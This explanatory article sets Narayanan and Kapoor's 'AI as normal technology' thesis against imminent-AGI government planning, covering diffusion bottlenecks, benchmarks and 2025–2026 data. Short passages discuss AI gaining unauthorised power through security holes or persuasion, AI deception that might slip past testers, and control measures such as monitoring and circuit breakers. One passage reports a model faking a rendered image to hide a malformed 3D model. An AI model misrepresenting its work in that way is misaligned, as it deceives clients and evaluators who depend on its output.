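# AI as normal technology and government planning for AGI

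## What is the "normal technology" view, and what does it object to in government planning?

The normal technology view is that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose effects unfold over decades and which people can keep under control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They wrote it against the expectation, common among the heads of AI companies, that machines will soon match and then far surpass people at almost all mental work, and remake society within a few years. The disagreement matters to governments because the two views call for different, and sometimes opposite, laws and budgets.

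Suppose two governments have different forecasts for AI. The first expects machines as able as people within three years. It drafts rules that would require a licence to train a large AI model and ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It also tightens export controls on AI chips, and its security services plan how to monitor the few companies that would still have powerful AI under these rules. A fifteen-year programme to retrain workers becomes a lower priority, because the jobs it prepares people for may disappear before the first class graduates.

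A government that expects AI to bring decades of gradual change would pay to digitise public records, because AI tools are of little use to an office that runs on paper. It would also fund the power grid and the screening of orders for materials a bioterrorist would need, and hire engineers into the agencies that regulate medicine and transport. It would favour open-weight models because they keep the market competitive and give defenders powerful tools.

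Narayanan and Kapoor would class most of the programme of a hypothetical government that expects AGI within three years as nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They favour resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A few measures fit both approaches. Reporting rules for AI accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers are no-regret policies, worth having whether human-level AI comes soon, late or never. The two approaches conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a ban might help to contain a runaway system, but argue that it would also leave fewer companies in control of the technology, which makes the ordinary dangers of AI worse. They doubt that a compromise between the two programmes would work.

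### AGI as a thing to plan for

The ministers with the three-year forecast are waiting for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. Experts have not agreed on a more precise definition or on a test for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

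Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, point out that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world more than a machine. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people, and no laboratory test of the system can settle that. Other definitions depend on whether the machine truly reasons or grasps cause and effect, which nobody knows how to observe reliably. In practice, most people use test scores. The forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their April essay, its forecasters put the chance of reaching parity by 2040 at 95%. That figure is a forecast of exam performance, so a minister would learn very little from it about when machines will replace professional workers.

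Because the threshold for AGI is vague, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, to which planners for AGI tend to compare it. The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable, and the bomb changed the war at once. They argue that AGI's arrival would be neither as clear nor as immediate in its effects. The vague threshold isn't enough to support their conclusion, since a danger can be real even if nobody can say exactly where it begins. They also need to argue that useful effects spread slowly and that people can withhold power from a capable machine.

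Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. Those who expect it soon after AGI usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster still. People with short timelines expect AGI or something like it within a few years. The best-known statement of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that also appeared in April 2025. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents in that scenario are better than people at virtually every task within two years. The two camps later wrote a joint piece, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the *AI 2027* camp expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with superintelligence, nanofactories and Dyson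 swarms (fleets of collectors that capture a star's energy) among the possibilities. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the familiar kind of economic growth, a little each year.

Imminent-AGI planning is government policy based on the assumption that AGI will arrive and have drastic effects within a few years. The assumption has to affect what the government does. A ministry that keeps a contingency file on AGI and otherwise carries on as before doesn't count, even if half its staff believe AGI is only a few years away.

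### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they call AI "normal technology." They describe present-day AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with large economic and social effects arriving over decades. They also prescribe treating it as a tool that people can and should control, and say this does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. A person can accept one of these claims without the others, for example by agreeing about today's systems but rejecting the forecast, or by accepting the forecast but still wanting strict licensing as insurance. The prescription also rests on the political principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and no data about AI could establish that principle.

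The forecast relies on splitting "AI progress" into four stages: invention (developing new AI methods and models), innovation (building products with them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (that use spreading through society). Laboratories can speed up invention, but the later stages depend on how quickly people, organisations and laws adapt.

Many readers took "normal" to mean minor, although the essay's second sentence puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. The word does not mean predictable either. They note that AI companions and the mental-health crises some people call "AI psychosis"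 surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. Prospect's complaint that AI is far more unknowable than electricity is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can foresee the effects and give this as a reason to prefer resilience to forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but accept that its abilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They forecast that its effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025 and interest in the essay jumped, they told their new supporters that they might have misunderstood it.

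The core of the "normal technology" thesis is close to a tautology, as the *guide* admits: a long causal chain runs from a new capability to a social effect, and people can intervene along the way. Almost anyone could accept that, including many who expect AGI soon. But its authors also make predictions that could turn out false, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They name the speed at which people adopt AI for high-stakes tasks as a measure to watch. In a footnote to the *guide*, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

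"AI as Normal Technology" limits how far ahead it tries to predict. The paper argues that an observer at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. It presents its view of the future as the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

### Capability and power

Slow diffusion might ease concerns about jobs, but it does not by itself explain why people would keep control of machines that become extremely capable. To explain that, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Capability is a system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the surrounding world, which depends on what people connect the system to and permit it to do. An AI system may be able to spot every error in a bank's accounts, but the bank decides whether it can also move the money.

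*AGI is not a milestone* illustrates the difference between capabilities and permissions with a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The definition lists capabilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. It also includes taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and giving directions to people, which are permissions that somebody has to grant.

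The worry about loss of control can then be split into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power lets them escape human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be prevented, so they work on alignment, the effort to make even an arbitrarily powerful system act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would let capability grow but limit the power AI systems have, using methods that engineers already use elsewhere: giving each program only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it while it runs, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. These methods don't require a person to approve every step, a kind of review that Narayanan and Kapoor think tends to decay into rubber-stamping anyway.

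Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies in a race would still limit the power they give AI, because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. They cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and was heading for closure by the time of the essay. This is a good example, but car crashes are highly visible failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the less favourable case of social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and neither the market nor regulators did much about it. Their argument from incentives is strongest for AI whose failures are easy to see and trace to a product.

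A sufficiently capable system might acquire power that nobody granted it, by exploiting a security hole or talking an employee into handing over a password. The distinction between capability and power therefore depends on how well security holds, which is one reason the prediction about persuasion matters so much to Narayanan and Kapoor. They also regard deception by AI systems, some of which researchers had already observed by 2025, as an engineering problem that developers can test for with AI's help. People who expect superintelligence reply that a machine much cleverer than its testers would pass the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that premise. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI, so they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They grant that in chess the human partner can do little better than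 defer to the machine. How many other tasks resemble chess is an empirical question, and they expect the number to be small.

The essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own. This is a considerable omission for a work addressed to governments.

### From the 2025 essay to STABL

Some readers soon accepted the view's claims about jobs but not its claims about danger. One was the journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their reply made clear that the two sets of claims rest on separate arguments. AI affects employment only after firms reorganise, but attackers don't need to reorganise anything to use it. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. This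 concession matters to governments because it means that slow diffusion doesn't protect against a small group with bad intentions.

In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it is precautionary, restricts parties not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they demand. So their objection to the three-year government is not to regulation itself. They consider American export controls on chips a modest step, and rank a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release relatively low on their scale of extraordinary measures.

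On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and a third researcher, Rishi Bommasani, announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the speed of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places the new group on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis measures how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis measures how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects.

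STABL's founders put technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks, at the top left. They find many AI chief executives there and, to their surprise, some of the industry's fiercest critics, who also assume that capability decides everything and so focus on slowing it down. People at the bottom right understand the bottlenecks well and want to keep them. They treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and think technology must adapt to them. STABL places itself at the top right, where its founders think there are few others.

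In medicine, for example, a determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of existing institutions replies that clinical trials will still take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but go on to ask whether trials could be made faster and what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation. A government that expects decades of gradual change could therefore end up in either right-hand corner, depending on whether it reforms its drug regulator or relies on it as it is.

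The chart is a little unfair to the top left. It has no obvious place for someone who has studied the bottlenecks carefully but still expects rapid change, because they have concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would get round most of them.

The view changed less between 2025 and 2026 than its new vocabulary might suggest. The April 2025 essay already used "transformative" in its opening lines. The authors still see human and organisational change as the slow step, still want resilience to be the central defence, and still look for ways to reduce risk beyond aligning models and restricting access to them. The biggest change was that recursive self-improvement became more prominent. The 2025 essay covered it in a few sentences, which described a gradual rise in automation as more likely than a sudden leap. In May 2025 the authors asked for early-warning systems, but in September they still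 wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that it would not lead to superintelligence in any case, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine. By November 2026, measuring progress towards self-improvement was the first item on STABL's research agenda.

The founders say they take the prospect seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. Those forecasts rely on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the founders agree that AI has advanced rapidly on these. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, which include much of research. In the first results from CRUX, their project for testing AI agents on long and messy work, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan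 to repeat the test regularly with newer models. The rejections are evidence against the claim that AI can already do a researcher's whole job. They are much weaker evidence about partial automation, since agents that never write an acceptable paper by themselves could still greatly speed up a laboratory's work.

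## Why would AI's effects take decades if its abilities grow fast?

A laboratory can put a new AI model online the same afternoon it finishes it, but a hospital that wants to use the model has to test it on its own patients, train its staff, rewrite its procedures and satisfy its regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slower work to determine how soon AI has its effects, however fast the models improve, because they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from using AI. Their forecast therefore depends on whether the obstacles to use are real and whether they would remain if AI became much better.

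### From a new model to a changed economy

The limits on invention are the weakest. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades, and shortages of chips and money have slowed the field before. Narayanan and Kapoor mention these limits but don't rely on them, so they don't have to settle how much AI can speed up AI research.

Innovation is harder to speed up because a model that does a task well enough for a demonstration usually has to become more reliable before anyone will pay to use it for work like payroll. For example, an AI agent that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and it can't correct them.

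Much of what an organisation knows is also tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. Staff know which supplier always delivers late and which rule the inspector cares about most. An AI product has to learn this on the job, in each sector and sometimes in each firm, and privacy law or the firm's reluctance may keep the developer from getting the data. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. But people won't use products much until they work better, which slows the improvement that comes from use.

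Adoption takes time because people have to change how they work, and counting users makes this change look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most of them used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If it saves about a quarter of the time in those hours, it reduces total working time by 0.125 to 0.875%.

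Those figures are dated, but the method still works for any later year. The gain is the share of hours multiplied by the share of time saved, so it grows if either does. The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of adults had adopted within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the survey counted people who barely used AI. They think AI adoption may even have been slower if measured by intensity of use, but this is a guess, since they give no hours of use for early computer users.

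Diffusion involves whole organisations and the law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises medical devices in the United States, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 applications in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

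The last obstacle is that some new knowledge, such as whether a drug works or a tax reform creates jobs, comes only from experiments on people. Societies restrict such experiments because they can hurt participants, and Narayanan and Kapoor think those restrictions should remain however clever the experimenter becomes.

### When mistakes are expensive

The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop through a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving it again. Unlike a lost game of chess, a crash can kill someone, so each round of driving could be only somewhat larger than the one before. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because the underlying technology was also immature for much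 of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't separate that delay from the delay due to caution.

The medical example in "AI as Normal Technology" fits its argument less well. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a tool that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. University of Michigan researchers later checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, even though it sent out alerts for 18% of patients, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

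Epic's own tests had looked much better partly because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The tool also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for sepsis already suspects it, so the tool was partly predicting what the doctor had just decided.

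Narayanan and Kapoor blame such errors on complex models, whose faults are hard to catch. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Epic tool as a penalised logistic regression, which is the sort of simple model that Narayanan and Kapoor say cautious fields prefer.

The bigger problem is that worries about safety should have slowed the tool's spread but didn't. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it, and according to Wong and colleagues, hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, after several studies had found that it performed poorly. So although the case is good evidence that mistakes in medicine can do serious harm and that a vendor's tests can mislead, it is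 poor evidence that worries about safety slow diffusion.

The successor Epic released in 2022 gives the argument better support. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Their main measure is roughly the chance that a tool ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so a coin toss scores 0.5. Across the four systems, the new tool scored 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. Yet with the new tool set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours. Hospitals still have to decide who checks the alerts and which to silence.

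A hospital also has to test how well the tool works on its own wards, because a good result at one hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* brings together earlier studies of the first version, in which the tool's score ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

### The electric factory

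Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economist Paul David's history of electricity to support their claim that diffusion takes decades. Electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station.

In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the move to a separate electric motor on each machine, which took from about 1880 to 1930. Many owners first kept the shafts and used each electric motor to turn a section that drove a group of machines, which didn't save them much. With a motor on every machine, they could remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.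 Devine considers the extra output from the same labour and capital more important than the energy saved.

Factory owners were slow to electrify mainly because their old factories still worked and so weren't worth replacing, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Electricity from the big utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914–17. In the 1920s, firms were investing in new plant, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had helped push real hourly wages in industry 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. Total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for some three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

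Only some causes of the electrical delay apply to AI. The largest applies weakly, if at all, because a firm can subscribe to a model without demolishing a building. The need to reorganise work applies much more strongly. Britain's experience is another reason to treat the 40-year figure with care. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country that adopts a technology later can copy what the pioneer had to learn by trial and error. But British manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, so copying the technology did not bring the American gains.

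As an analogy, electrification shows that a lag of decades can happen and how one came about, but it can't show how long the next one will be. David and Wright gave the same warning in 1999 to people who used the dynamo to predict how the computer would develop, because its development depended on business and policy decisions that nobody had yet made. The other parts of the mechanism are causal claims about AI, which researchers can test without waiting forty years.

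| Causal claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Products need local learning because much knowledge is tacit | A general model does specialised work well in unfamiliar firms, with no adaptation |
| People change their working habits slowly | AI assists most working hours within a few years of a good product's release |
| The large gains wait for firms to reorganise | Firms that keep their old routines gain as much as firms that redesign them |
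| Safety testing and law hold back high-stakes uses | Hospitals and courts take up new models as quickly as advertising agencies do |
| New knowledge needs slow experiments on people | Simulations reliably replace trials of drugs or policies |

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A hypothetical drug programme takes ten years, with four to discover a promising compound and six to test it on patients. If AI made discovery ten times faster, discovery would take 0.4 years and the whole programme 6.4. Even instant discovery would only cut the total to six years. Halving the length of the trials would save another three.

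The general formula is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and comes from computing. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In the drug example, *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 10, so the programme runs about 1.56 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), about 1.67 here, however large *s* becomes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people who work with AI. The new part of a task takes the place of the slow fraction, so the size of the routine part limits the gain from AI.

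The dispute is over whether the slow part would stay as it was, not over the arithmetic. AI might help discover compounds that fail less often. If one candidate in ten survives its trials today and AI raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, even though each trial would still take six years. Gustafson's law (1988), which *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites as the counterpoint to Amdahl's, rests on the similar idea that people with faster computers often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

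Economists ask how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements if they are needed together, like lorries and drivers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this the test of whether an input can become a bottleneck: it depends on how complementary the inputs are. A standard formula shows how much hangs on it. Let *X* be the amount of AI work and *L* the amount of human work, both starting at 1, and let output be

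*Y* = (½*X*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a higher ρ means that AI can more easily stand in for people. Now increase AI work a hundredfold and leave human work alone. If ρ is −1, output rises from 1 to 1.98 and can never pass 2. (This is Amdahl's law again, with *p* at one half.) If ρ is ½, output rises to about 30 and has no ceiling.

Much of the disagreement between the normal technology view and people with short timelines is about this one parameter, which nobody can yet measure for AI far more capable than today's. It may not be constant, either. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single fixed value of ρ for human and AI labour, which is an acknowledged simplification. Its 2025 version also omits laws that might reserve work such as judging court cases for people.

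Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to the whole economy in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They expect AI to affect sectors unevenly and the weakest sector to limit long-run growth. They note that even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged below 3% a year and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. They also expect automated work to become cheap and people to move to whatever machines still can't do, so what counts as "economically valuable work" will keep changing. Both predictions assume that some human work remains hard to replace. If AI could take over new tasks as quickly as people invented them, people would have no other work to move to.

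### What an exam score measures

People usually expect sudden economic effects from AI because it is improving rapidly on tests, so it matters whether those tests measure what people think they measure, a question known as construct validity. OpenAI's model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates in the bar exam, the American test for admission to legal practice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam rewards recalling legal knowledge, which is what language models do best, and neglects skills that are harder to examine. A computer can grade how well a model sorts legal requests by field, because that task has right answers. Automating the drafting of court filings would change the profession far more, but a draft has no right answer to check against, because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

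They think this pattern is general, and that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. They trust uplift studies more, because in these professionals try a product in realistic conditions. By April 2025, these studies generally showed modest benefits, with AI helping workers more often than replacing them, although some copywriters and translators had already lost their jobs.

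Even a perfect test of AI's ability at a task may not predict what happens to a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides compare this with projections that radiology will grow for decades. He doesn't think this is because of any known skill at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

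This objection is strong against forecasts that rest on exams, but weaker against tests made from real work, which Narayanan and Kapoor now run themselves. A test with poor construct validity can also overstate or understate how useful AI is, so the objection justifies distrusting high scores as a measure of usefulness, but not assuming that AI is useless.

### AGI without an arrival date

A government's plan to wait for AGI and then act would fail if, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the AI Snake Oil essay, AGI's arrival would be hard to identify and its effects gradual.

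Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay just after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. The essay imagines a far more competent system with the same design. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess program, but it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it. Such a system would meet some definitions of AGI and probably still fail badly at many real jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that people disagree because they have different kinds of work in mind, and the gap between general ability and a useful product varies enormously among them. When a model is released, it is still undecided whether it will transform the economy, so people can only call it AGI in a meaningful sense in retrospect.

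On immediate effects, they mostly repeat the argument that putting AI to use takes decades, but they extend it to rivalry between states. They doubt that any country can keep its methods secret for long, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them outside government laboratories. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They thought a lead of that size would mean little if adoption takes decades, and that China's larger handicap was in digitisation, cloud computing and training.

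The claim about immediate effects is only as strong as the diffusion argument behind it, which covers effects that need millions of adopters. A system that speeds up AI research needs only one adopter, the laboratory that built it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that recursive self-improvement could cause some sudden effects, and they point out that a system might count as AGI without being close to recursive self-improvement, or the reverse. So a government that took their advice and stopped watching for AGI would still have reason to watch for recursive self-improvement.

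### Would AGI fix the government itself?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the hope that AGI could get around slow institutions by replacing them. They criticize the idea that layers of officials garble a leader's orders and that AI agents would carry them out exactly. They report that one person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the American bureaucracy, saw no harm in firing large numbers of experts because AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of their jobs unnecessary. The remark comes from a single unnamed person, but it shows how this belief can lead to staffing decisions.

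Farrell and Shalizi's main reply is that officials do much more than carry out orders. They also choose between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American agency, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. A machine that optimises needs a single quantity to maximise, so somebody must first decide how much delay in relief a stronger recovery is worth. That is a political decision, which more computing power can't settle. Farrell and Shalizi also draw on the social scientist Herbert Simon's idea that officials at every level settle for solutions that are good enough and revise their goals as they go.

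They also expect AI to have its own blind spots. A statistical model that does well on average gives up some accuracy in rare cases. A clerk can use an unusual case to rethink what a rule means, whereas a model applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence. People will also try to fool the AI. Chinese provincial officials have long manipulated the economic statistics on which their promotions depend. If their superiors turned to AI-written reports, Farrell and Shalizi would expect the junior officials to start doctoring the documents that the AI reads.

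They think AI has some uses for the state. Language models are very good at translating between the jargons of different armed services, and could bring together facts now held in separate offices. They expect AI to make some processes more efficient and perhaps to run some without people, but they also expect the fights over who gains from this to continue.

The argument about goals applies to any AI, however capable, but it is limited because human officials can't optimise across such goals either. An AI that handled them as well as officials do, at a thousandth of the cost, would still transform the civil service, even though the politics would remain. The argument about rare cases is empirical, and it applies to AGI only if AGI develops from present methods, as Farrell and Shalizi assume. An agency could test it now by giving the same hundred unusual cases to its models and its most experienced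 clerks.

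## What do the data of 2025 and 2026 show about the speed of AI's effects?

By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved long-open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Over the past year, American output per hour of work had risen by a little over 2%, close to its usual rate. Both the normal technology view and the view that large effects will begin in 2028 predict this mismatch between AI's abilities and productivity growth, so the national figures can't settle the dispute. Studies that follow AI's work from the model to the customer are more informative, because they show where the gains are lost and how quickly firms can recover them.

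### What AI could do by late 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what the company's newest models did in tests before their release that November. They solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. They also helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

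AI had also become better at office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

How much people contributed to such feats is often unclear. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Students often build simple operating systems as coursework, so the agents could have found plenty of public code to copy. Google released neither the prompt nor the agents' code. The critics still count the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

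### Paid commissions

The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real commissions, comes closer to measuring usefulness. The Center for AI Safety developed it with the company Scale AI and gives results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The index consists of freelance projects such as floor plans, animated advertisements and web apps. According to The Decoder, there are 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total. According to Scale AI, professionals needed a median of about 11.5 hours per project, and the median value was $200. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

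The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or 6 of 240 projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's cheaper model, Opus 5.5.

Some of the rise to 15.8% came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, though half of the projects were worth $200 or less. Building a product around a model is part of the innovation stage, which the normal technology view expects to be slow, but here it took only months.

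The index is evidence against the view that AI's usefulness persistently lags behind its test scores. It is also evidence against the claim by Kapoor and colleagues that there is a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. The best score on open-ended work such as floor plans and advertisements rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. The chasm may still be growing in scientific research, where AI did badly in their own tests, but the claim can't hold for all open-ended work.

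The index measures only part of a job, though. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and a description of what to deliver, so somebody has already worked out what the client wants. Epoch AI, a research group, instead tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed every task in a smaller trial in February. By October, the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

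A score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could do without 65% of its staff, because if a third of a research plan is wrong, a colleague has to find the errors, and that may take as long as writing the plan. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* with six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. But the models have improved enough since February that a government shouldn't count on the remaining gap lasting for years.

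Checking the agents' work was a bottleneck. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models. When the judge graded two newer models, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, although people had accepted only 6.25% of its projects, and it scored Opus 4.8 more than twice as high as people had. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. An evaluator has to open the file in the right program and look at the geometry to notice this, which AI agents were still bad at. The index therefore overstates how much a client gains from an agent if the client can't check its work.

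Demand has shifted on the real freelance market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, along with new combinations of skills. This fits the idea that people move to work that complements AI. But work elsewhere on the platform may have declined, so growth in AI-related projects doesn't show whether freelancers as a group are better off.

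### Programmers: more code, slightly more software

AI's effects would most likely arrive quickly in software, where people adopted it early and work entirely on computers. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions to open-source projects. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, the share of new code in the United States that relied on AI rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025. The share in China was 12%. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the gains in output went to experienced ones.

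*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. The company would measure output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been made part of it, normally after a colleague has reviewed them. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

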